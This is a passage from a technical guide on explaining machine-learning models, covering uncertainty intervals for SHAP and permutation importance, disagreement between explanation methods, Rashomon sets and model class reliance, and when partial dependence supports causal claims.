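With a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 are nearly equal on real rows, so their product is close to the average of their squares, which is a sum of one curve in x1 and one in x2. ALE and the averaged SHAP values show these curves. The partial dependence curves stay flat because they also average over rows where x1 and x2 differ widely. The flat curves are correct by the definition of partial dependence, but this test only measures how well an explanation reproduces predictions on realistic rows. Someone who plans to change the columns separately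 needs a different test.

Selbæk and Hammer argue that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions and not from the binning. When they binned the model's own predictions without any explanation, the R² was only 0.781. But this comparison used fitted weights. With those weights, SHAP leads partial dependence by just 0.018, so the comparison doesn't show where the rest of the original 0.096 lead comes from.

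The study left out one dataset, magic_telescope. On that dataset, partial dependence reproduced a support vector machine's predictions far worse than a constant would have, and this single case dominated every average. The paper acknowledges that its theory warns of such failures and that leaving the dataset out removed evidence for its argument. The reported averages therefore make partial dependence look safer than it was. An analyst can run the same test on the model at hand instead of relying on averages over other datasets.

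Selbæk and Hammer also tested existing scores for explanation quality by deliberately damaging curves. Two of the scores, complexity and sparseness, favor explanations that concentrate the credit on a few columns. These two scores rated the intact explanation above the damaged one only about a third of the time. A third score, infidelity, measures how well attributions predict the model's response to small changes in a row. It worked well when the damage was added noise, but it rated intact curves above shuffled ones in only 35% of cases.

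### Repeating the computation

An explanation can change between runs for three reasons, and each needs its own interval.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What stays fixed | What the interval is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the method | The shuffles, or the random sets of columns | Model and rows | Checking that the computation has settled |
| Choice of rows | The calculation on resampled rows | Model | Claims about this model |
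| Retraining | Training on new samples, then the calculation | Training procedure | Claims about associations, or about the model's next version |

Confusing the variation between shuffles with the variation between samples of rows can make a result look far too precise. The permutation importance of x1 in model B is 0.55. Suppose we estimate it from 100 held-out rows. With a single shuffle, the estimate falls within about 0.34 of the true value 95% of the time. With 100 shuffles, an interval based only on the variation between shuffles has a margin of about 0.02, but the real margin is still 0.25 because every shuffle uses the same 100 rows. Halving the real margin takes four times as many rows.

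When observations are grouped, resampling has to draw whole groups. *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Sparse Recipe Reconstruction* (2026) uses 212 observations of 85 recipes. It computes intervals for permutation importance by resampling whole recipes 10,000 times. Resampling single observations would have treated repeated measurements of a recipe as independent.

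For retraining, *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) recommends computing the explanation for several retrained models and using a t-distribution for the interval. The usual formula is too optimistic here because the models share many training rows. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which the R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers for permutation importance, gives

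average ± t × s × √(1/k + n_test/n_train),

where k is the number of retrained models, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The uncorrected formula has only 1/k under the root. With 15 models and a third of the rows held out each time, the corrected interval is nearly three times as wide. Even so, *xplainfi* warns that such intervals don't contain the true value as often as they should.

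If retraining takes too long, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a partial substitute for tree models. It estimates how the Shapley values would change if a few extra rows with unknown targets fell into the tree's leaves. For example, a leaf with 5 defaults among 20 loans predicts 25%, and two more loans could move that to between 23% and 32%. The tree's splits stay the same, so the method misses cases where retraining would pick different columns.

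*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses separate random seeds for model training and the explanation method to distinguish the randomness each introduces. It also reports that a model's high confidence in a prediction doesn't guarantee a consistent explanation.

### When two methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that common methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also interviewed practitioners, 84% of whom had encountered this problem in their daily work.

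Many of these conflicts disappear once it is clear what question each method answers. For example, a negative Shapley value and a positive slope for the same column don't contradict each other. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions and correlated columns. It splits the data into regions where interactions and correlations matter less, so that the methods agree more within each region.

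Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks for when two methods give different explanations. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output, such as log odds, and use the same columns. The analyst then compares the reference data and how each method fills in missing columns, and next measures each method's sampling error against a much longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. If two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity, such a difference points to a mistake in at least one of them.

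Explanations may also differ because they describe different models, and no choice of explanation method can remove that kind of difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, and in 76.8% of cases their top three columns differed.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems, because a developer can choose how much of it a model shows. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding agreement to the training objective.

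### Readers who think they understand

Even a correct explanation can leave readers overconfident. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's predicted risk of default. Colours showed the Shapley values of the seven columns the model used. Participants could also enter made-up requests and see the predictions.

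The online group rated its understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average before seeing any Shapley values and 4.75 afterwards. Participants then described how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. The online group's average rating then fell to 3.64. In the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

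On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Some participants assumed that a column always raised or always lowered the prediction, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions.

People in the study became less confident after taking a test. In the online group, neither writing a description nor answering the questions lowered confidence much, and the large drop came only when people saw their results. The study doesn't show whether the Shapley values helped, because no group took the test without them. The questions were also hard, since six of the eight asked for the predicted risk to within a band of about 20 percentage points. Still, the procedure is easy to copy. Before relying on an explanation, readers can use it to predict the model's output for a few new cases and then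 compare their predictions with the actual output.

### What a report of an explanation must state

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items, and their example for a credit model fits into one paragraph. They specify 14 columns, 1,000 reference rows and the marginal version of TreeSHAP, and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. They also say that the calculation is exact and has no sampling error, but this is true only for those 1,000 rows, since another 1,000 would give slightly different values.

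A ranking of features by importance also leaves out the direction of their effects. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting direction separately, along with a measure of how well a simple linear summary fits the model. For f = 3(x1² − 1) + x2, with independent standard normal columns, the average absolute Shapley value is 2.9 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The ranking therefore puts x1 first, but doesn't show that the predictions have no overall direction in x1 and rise steadily with x2.

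At a minimum, a report should state:

- the model, the rows it was trained on, and the output explained, including its scale
- how the columns are coded and grouped, and which of them are strongly dependent
- the method and its version, with the loss for an importance score or the reference data for Shapley values
- the number of rows, and of shuffles or samples
- an interval, and whether it covers sampling, rows or retraining
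- the result of at least one check against a known answer
- whether the conclusion concerns the model, associations in the data or effects in the world.

An analyst with 1,000 held-out rows might report most of this for a single score in a few sentences: "Shuffling x1 raises model B's mean squared error by 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.63, from resampling the rows with the model fixed; 50 shuffles). The same code gives zero for a column the model ignores. Because x1 and x2 are correlated at 0.9, many of the shuffled rows are unlike the training data. The score measures how much this model relies on x1 and doesn't show what would happen after retraining."

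## Comparing models that predict equally well

Models that predict equally well can rely on the same columns to different degrees, and an interval around model B's importance scores doesn't capture that difference. Mean squared error is a single average over the test rows, so many functions can have the same error. On the table where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, model B predicts 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 and has an error of 1.05. The model 1.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 has the same error. Shuffling x1 adds 0.55 to model B's error and 4.35 to the other model's. Raising x2 raises model B's prediction and lowers the other model's.

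### How many rows it takes to separate two models

Model A, which predicts x1, has the lowest possible error on this table, 1.00. A test may still fail to show that it beats model B. On any row, A misses by the noise e, and B misses by e + D, where D is half the difference between x1 and x2. B's squared error minus A's is therefore

(e + D)² − e² = 2eD + D².

The noise has variance 1 and D has variance 0.05, so this difference has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05² = 0.205. On 100 test rows, the standard error of the mean is √(0.205/100), or about 0.045, which is only slightly smaller than the expected gap of 0.05 between the models.

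The gap equals two standard errors at about 330 rows. For a gap of size g in this table, the required number of rows is 16/g + 8. If the correlation is 0.99, the gap shrinks to 0.005 and the requirement rises to about 3,200 rows. Even with the required number of rows, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors in about half of all tests. Raising the chance of reaching two standard errors to 80% takes roughly twice as many rows.

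These figures assume that both models predict the same rows, so most of the noise cancels. If each model has its own 100 test rows, the standard error is 0.205 instead of 0.045, and telling the models apart takes about 6,700 rows for each. Comparing a new model's error with one published for different rows therefore gives very weak evidence about which model is better.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, analysts cannot determine which one generated the data. With enough rows, analysts could rule out B, and the remaining linear models would have weights and importance scores close to A's. But no number of rows can distinguish between rules that give identical predictions on every row that can occur.

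### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) observed that many different models often have nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. His example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 columns. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman's three sample equations use 14 different columns, and only one column appears in more than one equation.

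Neural networks and decision trees have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on a table with three columns, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Removing a random 2–3% of the training rows could produce a quite different decision tree that predicted almost equally well.

Later work turned the effect into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

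R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }.

Here F is the collection of models under consideration, and ε is the tolerance, either a fixed amount or a percentage of the reference model's error. The reference model is usually the best one found. Fisher and colleagues prefer to choose it in advance, for example by using a flowchart that a hospital already uses, because this simplifies the theory.

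For a linear model with weights b1 and b2 on our table, the error above model A's is

(1 − b1)² + b2² − 1.8 (1 − b1) b2.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the qualifying weights form a long, thin ellipse centred on A. Model B is at one end and 1.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 is at the other. The ellipse is long because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the predictions when the columns are nearly equal.

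### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues summarise the set by the lowest and highest importance that any of its models gives to a column. They call this range model class reliance. For the linear models on our table, using the rise in error as the importance score, the ranges are:

| Tolerance | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.24 to 2.94 | −0.005 to 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.55 to 4.35 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
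| 10% | 0.21 to 5.59 | −0.05 to 0.90 |

If the low end is well above zero, every good model relies on the column. If the high end is close to zero, no good model relies on it much, and an analyst can drop it at little cost. At a tolerance of 5%, every good linear model relies on x1, while some don't use x2 at all. (The slightly negative values come from models that give x2 a weight with the wrong sign, so that scrambling it helps.)

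At 10%, even the ranking can change, because the model 0.29 x1 + 0.71 x2 qualifies and its scores are 0.21 for x1 and 0.90 for x2. A test on 100 rows would not reliably distinguish this model from A either.

The low end of the range for x1 reaches zero at a tolerance of 19%, because the set then includes 0.9 x2, the best linear model without x1. The refit importance of x1 is also 0.19, because a column's refit importance, computed with the best models of the given kind, is the smallest tolerance at which the set includes a model that doesn't use that column.

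Separate ranges for each feature don't show which scores occur together in the same model. Two models give x2 its highest score, 0.45. The score for x1 is 0.55 in model B and 4.35 in the model at the other end of the ellipse. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore represents all of a model's scores as one point, and the points for all the models form a cloud.

Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect how COMPAS works, so they trained flexible models to predict the score itself for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The data covered 3,373 people and included age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They set the tolerance at 10%.

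Among the good models, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, and shuffling the other three columns multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex had at most a modest role in the score and mattered less than the other columns. The two ranges don't overlap, but allowing for sampling error widens them to 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, which overlap slightly. The conclusion also requires at least one of the good models to rely on race, sex and any stand-ins for them as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS.

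### The Rashomon importance distribution

A range depends on its two most extreme models, so it can change a lot when a few rows change. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* by drawing 500 resamples of an artificial table with 124 rows. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One column's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a model can predict well without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

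They propose a distribution in place of the range:

1. Draw a new sample of rows from the table, with replacement.
2. Find all the good models for that sample.
3. For each value k, compute the share of these models in which the column's importance is at most k.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

Every sample counts equally, however many good models it yields. Suppose a column has an importance above zero in four of the ten good models from one sample and in all 10,000 from another. The distribution then gives a 70% probability that the importance is above zero, whereas pooling the models would give more than 99.9%. With 738 samples, any such probability is within 0.05 of the value it would approach as more samples were added, with 95% confidence.

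In simulations with known equations, Donnelly and colleagues used a single table to compute an interval for each column's importance, then checked whether it contained the column's importance to the true function on 500 new tables. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Each competing method almost always missed the true value for at least one column.

They then looked for genes that help predict whether an infected cell has a high HIV load. One little-studied gene, LINC00486, had an importance above zero with a probability of 78.4%. Model class reliance was inconclusive for this gene because its range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. But the cells came from only two donors, and resampling cells can't show whether the result would hold in other people.

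The 78.4% is an average share of good trees, not the probability that the gene matters in the world. It counts every tree equally, so a group of nearly identical trees can dominate it. Donnelly and colleagues connect the distribution to the data-generating process by assuming that as a model's error approaches the true function's, its importances approach the true function's too. At an ordinary tolerance, the importances can still be far apart. Model B's error is only 5% above model A's, but its importance for x1 is 0.55, while model A's is 2.

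### Training a set of good models

The exact methods work for only a few kinds of model. For linear models, Fisher and colleagues find the two ends of the range by optimisation. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every tree within the tolerance, or samples from the list if it is too long. With neural networks or large forests, an analyst can approximate the range:

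1. Set aside test rows, and choose the loss and tolerance before computing any explanations.
2. Train models of several kinds, with different settings, random seeds and samples of the training rows. For each column of special interest, train some models without it.
3. Keep every model whose test error is within the tolerance of the best.
4. Explain each of these models with the same method, on the same rows.
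5. Report each column's lowest, median and highest score, together with the tolerance and the number of models of each kind.

The models in step 2 must differ in more than their training rows. If an analyst fits the best linear model to a fresh sample of 1,000 rows from our table, the weight on x2 has a standard error of about 0.07. Model B's weight of 0.5 is seven standard errors from the best model's, so refitting would almost never produce it. Refitting shows only the models that one training procedure tends to find, which can be a much narrower set than all the models that predict equally well. Adding a model trained without the column is an easy way to check whether the range should extend to zero.

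Using several kinds of model also matters. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched for good models across kinds and settings on nine datasets and found that importance values could vary substantially between kinds. To avoid training every candidate, their search algorithm predicts which settings are likely to qualify. They warn that sampling some settings too heavily can distort later analyses, so the median in step 5 describes only the models the analyst collected, not the whole Rashomon set.

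A large set of good models isn't necessarily varied. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing the order of the training rows and randomly switching off parts of the network produced the most good models on tabular data, but these models' predictions differed less than those of models produced by other sources of randomness.

A hundred good models may be enough for a stable importance ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured a column's importance by how much worse the best attainable trees got without it, and compared the ranking from the best 10,000 trees with rankings from fewer trees. On a table of bank data, the ranking from the single best tree had a Kendall's tau of −0.22 with the 10,000-tree ranking, meaning the two disagreed on the order of more pairs of columns than they agreed on. With the best 100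 trees, tau rose to 0.64 on the bank data and was at least 0.7 on 17 other datasets.

Software that trains many models automatically can supply the models to compare. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) builds Rashomon sets this way and displays the three columns that most often rank highest. It takes its importance scores from the training software, which provides none for some combined models, so the comparison excludes those models. Using permutation importance instead would include them.

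The tolerance should reflect either the smallest difference in error that matters in use or the smallest the test can detect. With 1,000 test rows, the formula from our example gives a detectable gap of about 0.016, or 1.6% of model A's error. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) also set the tolerance by a statistical test instead of a conventional figure such as 1%. They trained 1,000 neural networks on medical images, in 20 groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Accuracy varied by as much as 16% within one group, yet the test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group.

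The threshold used by Lockfisch and colleagues depends on the best network's error and the number of images, but does not account for all the networks being evaluated on the same images. A paired test might have excluded more networks. They also found that networks with high accuracy on the validation images often did worse on the test images. Picking the best of many models partly selects for luck, so it is safer to choose the reference model on one set of rows and apply the tolerance on another.

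### How often explanations match the data

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when researchers explain one good model and treat the result as a fact about the data. For the 2026 version, they reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% did this. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

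The 42.5% isn't a precise estimate for the field, because the reviewers collected most of the sample by screening search results until they had 150 suitable papers. Human coders and a language model classified the papers, and the humans re-examined any disagreements. Under the coding instructions, even "X is associated with higher Y" counted as a misuse unless the paper limited its claims to the model. Some of those associations may well be real, but a SHAP plot of one model isn't enough to establish them.

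To see how often such claims would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 tables with known equations. The tables had 10, 20 or 30 columns and varied in correlation and in the number of squared terms and interactions. For each table, they searched several kinds of model for the most accurate one, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and calculated two scores:

- Direction alignment is the share of cases in which moving a column changes its attribution in the same direction as the true outcome.
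- Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the columns' importances in the model and in the true equation.

Both scores were high on average but much lower in some cases. At worst, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing. Each additional five percentage points of accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment, but high accuracy did not rule out a poor explanation.

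Wang and colleagues then compared the ten best models for each table, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one table, the same column ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another, but this difference was unusually large. On average, a column's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of columns, or two places in a table with 20.

Three percentage points is a generous tolerance here. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 test rows, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one point, so a three-point gap probably reflects a real difference. Some of the variation in rankings may therefore come from models that were detectably worse.

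Wang and colleagues got the "true" ranking for strength by applying the same explanation method to the true equation. A mismatch therefore mostly means that the model learned a different function, not that SHAP described the model badly. They identify correlation as the main cause, but their design made that finding almost inevitable. In each table they made one column depend on another. In the 27 tables at the highest setting, the two columns were exact copies, so no method could have told from the data which one had more weight in the equation.

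Their most useful result concerns a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the truth. They measured how well the ten models agreed with one another, both in their rankings of the columns and in their predictions, and correlated this agreement with the alignment scores:

| Explanation method | Agreement between models in | Correlation with correct direction | Correlation with correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
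| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If the models' SHAP rankings agree, the ranking is much more likely to be right. Agreement between their predictions gives almost no information about whether the ranking is right. Wang and colleagues say that agreement between explanations is consistently the better guide, but for the direction of SHAP values, both kinds of agreement are equally weak guides.

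The correlation of 0.79 may partly reflect how close the columns are in importance. When several columns matter about equally, their ranks swap easily, which lowers both the agreement between models and the match with the true ranking. Low agreement is then still a useful warning, but only that the order of those columns is uncertain.

Averaging the ten models' explanations did not remove the failures. The paper is inconsistent about the details, since its main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, while its appendix reports a significant decrease, along with an improvement in LIME's strength alignment. Whichever is correct, the long tails remained. An average also hides disagreement between the explanations that would have alerted readers to a problem, so it is better to report the range as well.

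Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by other means. They cite a study that used SHAP to find columns that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those columns with a method designed for causal questions.

### When good models agree and are wrong

The value of agreement among models depends on which models the collection includes. Fisher and colleagues simulated a curved relationship but allowed only linear models. With moderate curvature, intervals based on model class reliance still contained the true function's importance as often as they should. With stronger curvature they did not, and larger samples generally made the problem worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong values. Adding flexible models to the collection would have helped, but it would also have widened the ranges.

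Comparing models that predict equally well cannot correct for a column missing from the table. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with data on loan defaults. When the only column was the share of an applicant's accounts that carried a balance, its importance range lay clearly above zero. With other columns added, the range included zero. An analyst without those other columns would have found the first one important in every good model.

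Their remedy is to widen the tolerance. The analyst first has to state how badly the true relationship could predict if the missing columns stayed fixed at any one value. This figure is a judgement that the data can't supply. A further allowance covers the limited number of rows:

√( (loss range)² × ln(C/δ) / (2n) ),

where C is an upper limit on the number of models in the true Rashomon set and δ is the accepted probability of missing one that belongs there. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 models and a δ of 5%, this adds 0.078 with 1,000 rows and 0.025 with 10,000. Compared with the usual tolerance of a few per cent, these are large additions, so the resulting ranges may be too wide to settle much.

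Models can also agree because they learned the same flaw from shared training data. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks in a group misclassified, so comparing the networks would never have revealed those errors. Leakage can have the same effect in tabular data. All ten kinds of model in the heart-attack survey lost accuracy without the columns for angina and chest scans, so comparing them would probably have shown wide agreement that these columns matter.

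## Going from the model to the world

Many published analyses, including many of the business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, draw conclusions about the world from an argument with two premises:

1. The model predicts the target accurately on new rows.
2. The explanation correctly describes how the predictions depend on a column.
3. Therefore, the target depends on that column in the same way.

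Tests on held-out rows can support the first premise, and checks against a known answer can support the second, but the conclusion can be false even if both premises are exactly true.

### An unrecorded common cause

Suppose Z drives both X and Y, but the table has no column for Z:

X = Z + e and Y = Z + u,

where Z, e and u are independent standard normal variables. Z might be air pressure, X the reading of a cheap barometer, and Y tomorrow's weather on some scale.

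X has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Y, so the best prediction of Y is X/2. Its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 2 for always predicting the average, and no model that uses only X can do better. The usual methods give these results for it:

| Method | Result for X |
|---|---|
| Individual curves, partial dependence, ALE | A straight line with slope 0.5 |
| Shapley value | x/2 |
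| Permutation importance | 1.0 |
| Refit importance | 0.5 |

All of these are correct. There is only one column, so correlated columns and unrealistic rows can't cause trouble. Yet raising X by one unit doesn't change Y, just as turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. If X is set to 2 in every row, the model predicts 1, but the average of Y stays at 0.

In an experiment that assigned X at random, with its usual spread, the model's error would be 2.5, worse than predicting the average. Shuffling X gives the same error because it leaves the recorded Y values unchanged, and an experiment would leave them unchanged only if X had no effect on Y.

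More rows would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. A column for Z would solve the problem, since the best prediction would then be Z itself and X would get a weight of zero. A rough measurement of Z would only partly solve it. If the table has a second barometer, W = Z + noise with variance 1, the best prediction is (X + W)/3, so X still has a slope of 1/3. If the noise in W has a variance of only 0.1, the slope of X is still about 0.08.

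### Why better models and explanations don't close the gap

Oh and Jin argue that improving either premise cannot make the argument valid. They call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model. Testing reliability requires only predictions and outcomes, and testing faithfulness requires only the model. Neither test uses information about the phenomenon's causal or mechanistic organisation, which they call its structure, so neither can show whether the model shares that structure.

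DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction, correctly showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped predict whether an image was positive. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted markers and lung tissue in the same way, so knowledge of radiology was needed to recognise that only the lung tissue was related to the disease.

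Testing a model at new hospitals can't expose its reliance on a feature that predicts well everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position a patient for the X-ray may be such a feature. If positioning and disease always go together, a model that relies on positioning makes the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which the model relies on, but researchers would have to create such a case deliberately or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

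In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can compute the same function through different internal steps, and perhaps only one of them works the way the phenomenon does. Both models are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who happens to have the right one holds a true belief about how the phenomenon works only by luck.

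This last case matters more for research on the inner workings of neural networks than for most explanations of tabular models. Partial dependence, permutation importance and marginal Shapley values depend only on a model's predictions, so they would be identical for the two models. For these methods, it matters whether "every possible input" includes values that someone has forced on a column. A model that correctly predicted the outcomes of forcing those values would be right about the column's effect, whatever its internal steps. X/2 is the best possible prediction for barometers that nobody has touched, but it fails once someone turns the needle.

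Oh and Jin also distinguish between explaining how a phenomenon actually works and explaining how it might work. In their view, a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't establish how it actually works by themselves. They can support an account of how it might work, but only with outside support, such as an existing theory, similar evidence from a system that scientists already understand, or a feasible test. Most claims about a column are testable in some way, so the last condition is easy to meet.

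One reply comes from reliabilism, which Durán defends in the context of machine learning. On this view, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody knows why the process works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. Someone can reasonably use a barometer to forecast the weather without knowing anything about air pressure. But a good record of predicting Y does not show that a model can predict what happens when someone changes X.

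Another reply is that machine-learning models are like idealised scientific models, such as a frictionless plane, which people can learn from even though they are false in some respects. Sullivan defends a version of this, drawing on work by Elgin and others. Oh and Jin agree that a model needn't be literally true to be useful. However, Sullivan's account also requires evidence linking the model to its target, and even with that evidence, the model supports only claims about how the phenomenon might work.

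They also consider building causal assumptions into the model before training. A faithful explanation might then describe the real structure, but only because the modeller put it there. That is true of the structure, but such assumptions can still make the data more informative. If a researcher correctly assumes that Z is the only common cause of X and Y, and records Z, the researcher can use the data to estimate the size of X's effect on Y, which the assumption alone could not provide.

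### Asthma and pneumonia

The hospital model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death came from a project in the mid-1990s. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

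The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. So they chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could see its asthma weight and change it by hand.

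Caruana and colleagues later used 46 columns of data on 14,199 patients to train a more accurate model that people could still read. The model is a sum of one-column curves and ten two-column surfaces. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care as well.

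The second premise holds here, because the curves are the model. Caruana and colleagues say that the curves explain the predictions accurately but still reflect correlation. They propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term is safer than retraining without the column, because a retrained model could recover part of the same effect from related columns, such as wheezing.

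Either edit depends on a doctor noticing that the curve looks wrong. But the problem affects every column, because the target is death under the care patients actually received, while the hospital needs to know the risk of sending them home. Suppose very old patients also received extra care. The curve for age could still rise, as doctors would expect, yet understate the danger of sending an old patient home.

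### When partial dependence shows an effect

In some circumstances, a curve from a predictive model does show what changing a column would do to the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 for estimating effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = v)] = E[ E[Y | X = v, C] ].

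Here do(X = v) means that someone sets X to v, C stands for the other columns, and the outer average runs over all rows, whatever their own X. Under squared error, the ideal model's prediction is the inner expectation, so averaging its predictions with X set to v gives the right-hand side. The right-hand side equals the left if C meets two conditions:

- No column in C is a consequence of X.
- C blocks every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

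In the barometer example, the chain X ← Z → Y is a back-door path, and including Z blocks it. Zhao and Hastie add that the model must predict well and that someone must know enough about the subject to defend the two conditions. The table must also contain many different values of X for each kind of case in C, or the curve relies on extrapolation.

Adding columns can violate the first condition. Suppose X and Y are independent standard normal variables, and the table also contains W = X + Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. X and Y might be two unrelated talents, and W a score on an entrance test that depends on both. The best prediction of Y from X and W is (W − X)/2, so the partial dependence curve for X has a slope of −0.5. Without W, the curve is correctly flat. But including W cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5, so an analyst who chose columns by accuracy would keep it.

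Zhao and Hastie use partial dependence to study how air pollution, measured by nitrogen oxides, affects house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that nitrogen oxides don't affect any of the other predictors, and that those predictors block every back-door path between pollution and price. In the three kinds of model they train, predicted prices barely change until pollution reaches about 0.67 in the dataset's units, and then they drop. One of the curves behaves oddly just before that point. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or a variable missing from the data causes the drop.

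Their first assumption is also debatable. If richer residents leave polluted areas, pollution affects prices through the share of poorer residents, which is also a column in the table. Extrapolation is another concern, as it was for Borgonovo and colleagues' linear regression on the same table.

### When another column is part of the effect

A mediator is a column that X affects and that in turn affects Y. Partial dependence holds the mediator fixed while X varies, so the curve leaves out the part of X's total effect that runs through it. The direct effect also excludes that part.

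A feature's total effect and its effect with the other columns held fixed can have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, prices tend to rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but a random forest's individual curves fall with distance, mainly in the areas nearest the centres. Zhao and Hastie interpret this to mean that people will pay more to live near the centre, other things being equal, but that areas near the centre have drawbacks, such as more crime. They treat the raw trend as the total effect because the other columns are unlikely to determine where an area is.

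Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an artificial example with exact equations. Parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' average starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise and S = F − P² + noise.

P lies between 0 and 1.5, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best prediction of S from P and F is F − P². To show how a model's predictions respond to P, Loftus and colleagues use an assumed causal model of the input columns:

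1. Draw a causal graph of the columns and write an equation for each column that P affects.
2. For each row, work out how far these columns deviate from what their equations predict.
3. Set P to a new value, recalculate the affected columns and keep each row's deviations.
4. Get the predictions for the altered rows, average them, and repeat for other values of P.

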